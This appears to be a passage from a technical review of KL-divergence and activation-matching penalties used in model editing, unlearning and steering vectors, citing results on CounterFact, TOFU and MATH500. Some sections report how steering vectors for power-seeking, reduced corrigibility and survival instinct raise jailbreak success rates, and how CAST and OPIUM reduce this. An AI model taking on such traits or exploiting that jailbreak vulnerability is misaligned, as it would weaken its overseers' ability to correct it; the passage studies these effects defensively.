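KnowledgeEditor, the KE editor from the CounterFact comparison, uses a limit of this kind. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) train a network to predict the weight change for a new fact while keeping the summed forward KL on other inputs below a margin m. Because a small margin at the start could make the task impossible, they begin with a larger one and multiply it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of the validation edits succeed, until it reaches a chosen minimum.

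They also tried a limit on the length of the weight change. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded and the percentage of other predictions that stayed the same, for a fact-checking model and a question-answering model.

| Method | Fact-checking edits | Fact-checking predictions kept | Question-answering edits | Question-answering predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL limit | 98.8 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
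| Length limit | 99.1 | 45.1 | 99.1 | 46.7 |
| Fine-tuning all layers, no limit | 100.0 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 67.6 |

The editor with the length limit did more damage than fine-tuning with no limit, so its limit was probably too loose, and the comparison is weak evidence against length limits in general. The KL limit applies only during the editor's training, so nothing checks the divergence when the finished editor changes a fact, and a particular edit can exceed the margin. A limit on average divergence can also leave similar subjects unprotected, as KE's low neighborhood score on CounterFact illustrates.

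### Multipliers for steering vectors

Steering vectors for traits such as power-seeking can make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reduces this side effect with CAST (Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering). CAST learns one direction, removes the steering vector's component along it, and rescales the result to the original length.

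The main loss penalizes any drop in refusals on harmful prompts compared with the unsteered model. On prompts that elicit the trait, the KL divergence between the model steered with the repaired vector and the model steered with the original must stay below 0.003 or 0.005 nats per token, depending on the model. On harmless prompts, words typical of refusals must not become more likely than in the unsteered model. The limit on refusal words can be set to zero because it uses only their part of the KL sum, which can be negative.

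The multipliers behave as intended in the training curves for Qwen2.5-14B. At first, steering with the repaired vector causes too many refusals of harmless prompts, and the corresponding multiplier rises for about 150 steps until it corrects this. The limit on the steering effect is easy to meet early on, so its multiplier falls, then rises again once the optimizer starts to weaken the trait to improve safety.

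At a steering strength of 1, the original vectors raised the average jailbreak success rate from 24.5% to 35.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% on Qwen2.5-14B, and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. With the repaired vectors, the rates were 15.7%, 7.5% and 2.3%. The repaired vectors kept an average of 88% of the original steering effect on Qwen2.5-14B and more than 100% on the other two models.

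Both limits were necessary. In a test on Llama with one trait, the steered model refused harmless prompts 13.2 percentage points more often than the unsteered model when the limit on refusals was removed, and 50.4 points more often when both limits were removed.

Li and Kasneci also varied the limit on the steering effect for the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-14B. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, and the trait score runs from 0 to 10.

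| Limit (nats per token) | Jailbreak success, points | Trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +9.85 | +1.64 |
| 0.001 | −2.74 | +1.52 |
| 0.005 | −3.36 | +0.98 |
| 0.01 | −4.00 | +0.65 |

The strictest limit gave most of the safety gain and kept 93% of the trait. Loosening it tenfold improved safety by only 1.3 points and removed more than half of the trait. This result comes from one vector on one model, but it shows why a sweep should include strict limits.

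The multipliers don't remove the need for tuning. Li and Kasneci tuned the starting values and step sizes for each model. On Llama, the starting value still mattered because the multiplier for the steering effect began at 0.15 and could fall by at most 0.000125 per step. Reaching zero would have taken at least 1,200 steps, probably more than the whole run. The optimization problem is also nonconvex, so the method doesn't guarantee that the final vector meets the limits. Repairing one vector took about 90 minutes on one A100 GPU for the two smaller models, and two hours on an H200 for the larger one.

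### An augmented Lagrangian for unlearning

The first phase of *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* raises the loss on the forget set while holding the prediction loss on less related retain examples at its original value. The objective adds λc + (μ/2)c² to the forget term, where c is the change in that retain loss and μ is a fixed coefficient. After each step, λ increases by μc.

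The gradient of the retain loss then has an effective weight of λ + μc. With μ = 10 and λ = 0, the weight is immediately 1 if the retain loss is 0.1 too high, and 2 if it is still 0.1 too high at the next step. The squared term's contribution depends on the current damage, and λ keeps growing for as long as the damage lasts. This is useful when the forget loss has no lower limit, since a fixed weight may eventually be too small.

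The method constrains a prediction loss, which can go above or below its original value. A KL version would replace c with KL − ε and keep λ nonnegative.

### A KL limit on steering strength

One can choose the strength of a finished steering vector directly from a KL limit ε. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* does this for a vector that makes models reason more briefly. Let δ be the vector of changes in all the logits, and let a be its length per unit of strength. If the logits respond linearly, the bound KL ≤ ¼‖δ‖² means that any strength up to 2√ε/a keeps the KL within ε. The paper sets ε to 0.001 nats, which limits ‖δ‖ to 0.063. If the response is curved, a further correction lowers the strength.

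The calculation takes seconds and needs only 50 hidden states, but the limit isn't guaranteed for every state because it uses the median of *a* over those 50. For a state with twice the median sensitivity, the bound is about 0.004 nats instead of 0.001. The calculation also measures divergence on the kind of prompt that the vector is meant to change, so it doesn't replace a test on retain prompts.

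On the MATH500 benchmark, steering shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's average reasoning from 3,984 to 1,543 tokens, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. In a sweep over steering strengths, accuracy began to fall close to the strength chosen by the formula. A small limit per token can allow such a large change in length because divergence adds up along a text. At 0.001 nats per token, the total over 1,543 tokens is about 1.5 nats.

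### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Gradient projection avoids a penalty weight altogether. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, apply it to unlearning, where they say that the retain weight in gradient difference is typically 1 and the forget term tends to dominate. Their method, Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU), computes a gradient g_u for the forget loss and a gradient g_r for the retain loss. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves forgetting would raise the retain loss. GRU then replaces g_u with

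$$\tilde g_u = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if g_u = (2, −1) and g_r = (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (2, 0). A small step along it leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. If the two gradients don't conflict, GRU leaves g_u as it is.

Wang and colleagues report that GRU improved both forgetting and utility on TOFU for every forget loss they tested. On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, it raised log forget quality for gradient ascent from −16.9 to −3.5, but the unlearned model still differed significantly from one trained without the forget set.

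GRU requires a separate retain gradient at every step and a running average of that gradient, which takes about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at two bytes each. It also adds two settings, the speed of the running average and the maximum gradient length. Wang and colleagues searched a grid of 12 values for one and 7 for the other. They note that the method depends heavily on the quality of the retain data.

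GRU uses cross-entropy as its retain loss. With a KL loss, the retain gradient g_r would be zero at the start, so projection would not change the first step. Later, projection would keep each step from increasing the divergence to first order, but unlike a penalty, it would not reduce divergence that had already accumulated from small errors.

An average can also stay constant while the values for individual examples change. The second phase of *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* repairs answers to retain examples closely related to the forget set. With ordinary projection, the average forget loss stayed stable, but accuracy on the forget set rose because the loss fell almost to zero on some forget examples and rose on others. The method therefore also penalizes changes in the distribution of losses.

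### Choosing λ on held-out prompts

The following procedure uses separate retain prompts for training, validation and the final test:

1. **Fix the units.** Sum the KL over the vocabulary and average it over tokens. Record the direction of the KL, the batch sizes, the scale of the target loss and the number of steps along with λ.
2. **Run once without a penalty.** Record how far the target loss falls and how large the divergence on the retain prompts becomes. Their ratio is a reasonable first guess for λ. If the target loss falls by 3 and the divergence reaches 0.3 nats, start near 10.
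3. **Sweep widely.** Try weights about a factor of three apart, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, with everything else unchanged. Check that training is stable and has run long enough for the penalty to act.
4. **Measure both sides.** For each run, measure the wanted change on new target prompts. On the validation prompts, measure the average and the highest divergences for each kind of prompt, along with accuracy or refusal rates.
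5. **Choose by a limit set in advance.** Among the runs that stay within the damage limits, take the one with the strongest wanted change. If none achieves enough of it, change the retain set or the method before relaxing the limits.
6. **Refine and repeat.** Try weights between the best run and its neighbors. For small interventions, doubling λ should cut the divergence about fourfold. Repeat the best settings with several random seeds, and for steering vectors, at the highest strength planned for use.
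7. **Use the test prompts once.** Evaluate only the final choice on them. If their results lead to another change in λ, a new test set is needed.

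## Where the divergence is measured

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer to "Where is Pike Place Market?" from "It is in downtown Seattle" to "It is in downtown Paris". A KL penalty on the first word of the answer could be close to zero, because both models start with "It". The size of the penalty therefore depends on the token positions where it compares the two models. It also depends on the preceding text and on whether it compares next-token distributions or hidden activations.

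### Token positions

The table gives invented probabilities for the original answer. "Paris" gains all the probability that "Seattle" loses.

| Position in the answer | Token | Unmodified model | Modified model | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | in | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 4 | downtown | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | Seattle | 0.98 | 0.05 | 2.9 |

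A penalty at the last prompt token uses only the first row, so it is zero. The average over the answer tokens is 0.58 nats. Averaging over every token adds five predictions within the question, which the edit doesn't change, and lowers the result to 0.29 nats. In a chat, the user writes the question, so changes in how the model would predict its words matter little. General text such as a Wikipedia passage isn't divided into question and answer, so every token is useful.

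The last position is a good choice when the prompt stops just before the fact, as CounterFact's prompts do (e.g. "Pike Place Market is in the city of"). But chat models tend to answer in full sentences, so the distribution right after a question may only determine how the answer opens. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE questions. Of the answers that a judge model considered correct, only 0.5% matched the benchmark's exact wording.

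They still measure KL at the last prompt token, because later answer tokens can be easy to predict from earlier ones, and such tokens mostly dilute a KL average. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. On the questions Llama got wrong, it still predicted 37.6% of the correct answer's tokens when given the preceding ones, compared with 40.6% on the questions it got right.

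The word that matters comes last in the Seattle example and first in this one, so no single position is reliable. Measuring the divergence at every answer token covers both cases, as long as the largest value is reported along with the average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring at a single position, as they do, misses longer-range effects and other valid continuations.

### The text before each position

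The divergence at the fifth word also depends on the four words before it. Suppose the penalty is computed after "It is in downtown", but the modified model begins its answer with "You can find it near the Louvre". The penalty then never measures the divergence in the context that the user will see. The preceding text can be fixed text from a dataset or a continuation written by either the unmodified or the modified model.

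The chain rule for KL divergence connects these choices to the two directions of KL. If P and Q are distributions over whole responses y to a prompt x, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The divergence KL(P‖Q) between whole responses is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over text sampled from P. In forward KL, P is the unmodified model, so the preceding text should come from that model, while reverse KL calls for text from the modified model. Summing the per-token divergences over Wikipedia text generally gives neither forward nor reverse KL. MISVO's penalty also departs from the formula because it approximates reverse KL with text from the unmodified model.

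Small per-token divergences add up. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a response of 500 tokens. A reverse KL of 5 nats is large enough that the modified model could be writing only the kind of response that made up 0.7% of the unmodified model's output.

A small change can also lead the model to produce text that a fixed dataset doesn't contain. Suppose that at every position, an intervention raises the probability of a token that starts a repetitive loop from one in a million to one in a thousand. Forward KL at each position is only about 0.001 nats. But over 500 tokens, the modified model has a 39% chance of entering the loop, where the divergence may be several nats per token. A penalty computed on the dataset misses that divergence because the dataset has no loops. Using continuations from the unmodified model would help little, because only about one in 2,000 would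 contain the token.

Text from the modified model would include the loops but not any kind of answer the model has stopped giving, so detecting that loss requires measuring forward KL on the unmodified model's text.

Cost also differs. One can generate the unmodified model's continuations once and store them, while the modified model's text needs regenerating as training proceeds.

### Experiments with self-generated text

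Two groups compared training on fixed text with training on text generated by the model itself. Both studied the data used to teach a new task, so their results are indirect evidence about retain penalties.

*Retaining by Doing* trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured how much accuracy fell on others. On Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training on MMLU answers from a 70-billion-parameter model raised MMLU accuracy by 11.1 percentage points but lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own current answers, raised MMLU accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

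Answers from the initial model, filtered for correctness, did not prevent severe forgetting. Forgetting was mild or absent when the researchers had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch. This suggests that text collected once at the beginning can become a poor substitute for the model's current output.

It is surprising that training on the initial model's answers failed, given a theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues. They prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the distribution with the least reverse KL from that model among all distributions that are always correct. If 20% of the model's answers were correct, that divergence would be ln 5, or 1.6 nats. Supervised training on the filtered answers should therefore keep the model close to the original. In practice, this training applies cross-entropy to a limited number of answers, which the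 model can memorize. A KL penalty on the same text might do better.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from learning from incorrect answers. On science questions, they compared two methods that train on the model's current answers with two that train on a fixed set of answers. In each pair, one method also learned from incorrect answers. The two methods that used current answers forgot less and reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence, whether or not they learned from incorrect answers.

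An explicit KL penalty added little to reinforcement learning in *Retaining by Doing*, which compared a penalty weight of 0.05 with no penalty. The trade-offs were similar except for the Llama models on an instruction-following task. Reinforcement learning already caused little forgetting, so a penalty had little to prevent. Steering and unlearning often cause more, so the result does not show that a penalty is unnecessary for them.

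### Activation matching in RMU

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) measures change inside the model. Li and colleagues, a different group from the one behind MAGE, introduced it in 2024. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives its loss, which in this notation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,r\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\big\|^2$$

h_θ(x) is the modified model's activation at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the unmodified model's. r is a random unit vector, and c sets the target's length. The first term pushes activations on forget texts toward the random target, and the second keeps activations on retain texts where they were. Gradients flow back from the chosen layer to the weights selected for training, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains.

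If the layers after the chosen one are unchanged and the activations match exactly at every token, the output distributions match too. A retain loss of zero therefore implies a KL divergence of zero on the same texts. The computation can also stop at the chosen layer, which saves time.

RMU can lower scores on questions about hazardous biology without greatly reducing MMLU, according to *Don't Forget It!* (2025). But *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), which used WikiText as the retain set, found that most RMU settings either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed it. For Llama-3 8B, the search covered retain weights from 1 to 10,000 and selected 1,000. That weight does not carry over to a KL penalty or to another model, because RMU's retain loss is a squared distance between activations. If activations are ten times as long, the same relative change makes the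 loss 100 times as large.

### What each depth misses

When the activations don't match exactly, distance and KL can rank two changes in opposite order. Suppose the Fisher matrix at some layer has the value 10 along one direction and 0.001 along another.

| Change in the activation | Squared distance | Approximate KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 along the sensitive direction | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 2 along the insensitive direction | 4 | 0.002 |

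The second change has 100 times the distance of the first but only a hundredth of the KL. A distance penalty would therefore fall mostly on a change that hardly affects the prediction. It can even block the wanted change by penalizing movement that would not have affected the output.

KL at the output has the opposite weakness, since it can miss changes in the activations that don't affect the next token. After "Obama was a president of the United States of", the next word is "America" even if the intervention has altered what the activations encode about Obama's birthplace, so KL at that position is near zero. Later tokens can still draw on the altered activations, and the damage appears when the text reaches his birthplace. Measuring KL along a longer text can detect this if the text reaches the relevant fact.

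The evidence does not clearly favor measuring divergence at one depth. The G-effect study found that retention based on hidden activations was unstable. In the toy network of Shenfeld and colleagues, changes in hidden activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for forward KL and 93% for reverse KL. Their language-model experiments were more favorable to a different internal measure, based on whether the same texts remain neighbors in activation space. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, with similar accuracy on the new task. Large changes in activations may therefore be harmless if the activations keep their relations to one another.

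### OPIUM

*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) applies activation matching to steering vectors. It starts with a vector v_A that produces a wanted trait but also makes the model comply with more harmful requests. It then searches for a new vector v that minimizes

$$\big\|z_m^{v}(x_A) - z_m^{v_A}(x_A)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|z_m^{v}(x_B) - z_m^{0}(x_B)\big\|^2$$

Here z_m^v(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x, at a layer m after the one where the method adds v. On the harmless prompts x_A, the new vector should have the same effect as the old one. On the harmful prompts x_B, the activations should match those of the unsteered model. The search begins at v = v_A, where the first term has no gradient, so the second term determines the first step. After every step, OPIUM rescales v to its original length so that the optimizer cannot just shrink it.

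Aravindan and colleagues tested corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) and survival instinct on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. They used 32 prompts of each kind for the optimization. Their trait score is the share of probability on the answer that shows the trait, as opposed to a neutral one. They also measured attack success on 320 harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original corrigibility vector raised attack success from 28.7% to 45.0%. The results with OPIUM depended on the comparison layer.

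| Model and trait | Unsteered attack success | Comparison layer | Attack success with OPIUM | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, corrigibility | 28.7% | 22 | 28.4% | 68.7% |
| | | 24 | 26.6% | 68.7% |
| | | 26 | 32.2% | 69.0% |
| | | Logits | 34.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama, survival instinct | 25.6% | 19 | 22.5% | 64.7% |
| | | 21 | 21.9% | 64.3% |
| | | 23 | 23.7% | 64.5% |
| | | Logits | 17.2% | 68.8% |

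On Qwen, all four choices of where to measure the divergence removed most of the extra vulnerability, but an intermediate layer worked best and the logits worst. On Llama, measuring at the logits gave both the lowest attack success and the highest trait score. Aravindan and colleagues suggest that safety-relevant information sits at different depths in the two models, and they have no principled way to choose the layer in advance.

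OPIUM's formula implies that it uses the same squared distance on the logits. If so, the logit rows do not test a KL penalty. Squared distance gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones, and it penalizes adding a constant to all logits, even though this changes no probabilities. Some differences between layers may also be noise, because unsteered Qwen had an attack success rate of 28.7% in this experiment and 32.5% in another with the same number of prompts from the same benchmark.

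The other experiment started with a refusal vector and reversed the roles. The new vector had to make the model match the one steered by the original vector on harmful requests and the unsteered model on harmless ones.

| Model | Full compliance with harmless requests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unsteered | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen, OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
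| Llama, unsteered | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Llama, refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama, OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

On Qwen, OPIUM restored compliance with harmless requests but lost almost three quarters of the safety gain. On Llama, it scored about halfway between the unsteered model and the original vector on both measures. Halving the original vector's strength might have worked equally well, if the vector's effects are proportional to its strength.

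OPIUM matches only the activation at the last prompt token, so, like KL measured at that position, it can miss a model that begins its reply like the unsteered one and diverges later. The unsteered model can also be the wrong reference. If a vector makes the model answer in French, a safe refusal should be in French too, but matching the unsteered model pulls the refusal back toward English. An output KL penalty with the same reference would have the same effect.

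### KL as a measure of damage

Researchers can also use KL to evaluate interventions that had no KL penalty. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues introduced neighborhood KL divergence, which is the forward KL over the whole next-token distribution, averaged over prompts about similar subjects. They introduced it because CounterFact's neighborhood score compares only two tokens, the true answer and the inserted one. That score may not change if an edit that places the Louvre in Rome also makes "Vatican" more likely on other prompts.

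Putting the edited statement before the prompts raised this divergence on GPT-J much more for ROME and MEMIT than for capped fine-tuning. The table shows how many times larger the divergence became on two smaller models.

| Model | Capped fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 1.0 | 16 | not tested |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 22 | 31 |

The methods differed much more in KL divergence than in neighborhood score. On GPT-2 XL with plain prompts, ROME scored 0.76 and MEMIT 0.77, but ROME's divergence was five times MEMIT's. With the statement placed before the prompt, ROME's score fell to 0.14 and MEMIT's to 0.32.

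KL divergence also removes the effect of the added sentence, because it compares both models on the same text. When the sentence was added, the neighborhood score of fine-tuned GPT-2 medium fell from 0.52 to 0.21, and the unedited model's score fell nearly as much, from 0.75 to 0.46. The fine-tuned model's drop could be mistaken for newly revealed damage if viewed alone, but the KL divergence stayed the same.

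Liu and colleagues used KL in a larger test, making 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT. They varied the weight of the term that limits changes to stored associations. The table shows results on a version of CounterFact. Its second column gives the share of prompts where the true answer stayed more probable than the inserted one, and its last column gives the share where the most likely next token stayed the same.

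| Weight of the protective term | True answer preferred | Forward KL (nats) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (usual value) | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

At the usual weight, the accuracy score fell by less than two points, but the top token changed on almost a quarter of the prompts. AlphaEdit and MEMIT had nearly equal accuracy scores, 87.2% and 87.7%, but their KL divergences were 0.63 and 0.43 nats. Liu and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's higher divergence to its protected subspace, which in practice preserves other associations only approximately.

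They argue that KL is the better metric because it closely follows the weight of the protective term. The argument is partly circular, since the term and the metric both measure how far the model has moved from the original. That movement isn't always damage, since replacing "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" with "MIT" raises KL without making the answer wrong.

Their zsRE results may contain many such changes. At the usual weight, the top token stayed the same on only 43.6% of unrelated questions, but the share of exact correct answers rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. Training on 2,000 short answers probably made the model answer other questions more briefly too, which would register as damage under KL even though it improves the accuracy score.

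### Low divergence and lost ability

KL can be low on the prompts where it is measured even when an edit causes damage on other prompts. On GPT-2 XL with plain prompts, capped fine-tuning had about five times the divergence of ROME, so ROME looked safer. When the edited statement came before each prompt, ROME had more than three times the divergence of fine-tuning, and its neighborhood score was 0.14, compared with 0.38 for fine-tuning.

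A model can also lose ability on prompts where KL is low. If the correct answer's probability drops from 0.51 to 0.49 and a wrong answer's rises from 0.49 to 0.51, KL is only 0.0008 nats, but a model that always outputs its most likely token now gets the question wrong.

Tasks with many steps are more vulnerable to small changes in token probabilities. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, of which 20 are critical, and the chance of getting each critical token right falls from 99% to 97%. The chance of a fully correct solution falls from 82% to 54%. Forward KL is about 0.009 nats at each critical token, and if the other tokens are unaffected, the average over the solution is only 0.0009 nats.

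The sum of the KL divergence over the response is a better warning sign than the average. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can differ between the two models by at most √(KL/2). In this example the sum is about 0.18 nats, so accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points, and it actually fell by 27. To guarantee a change of at most one point on these prompts, the sum would have to stay below 0.0002 nats.
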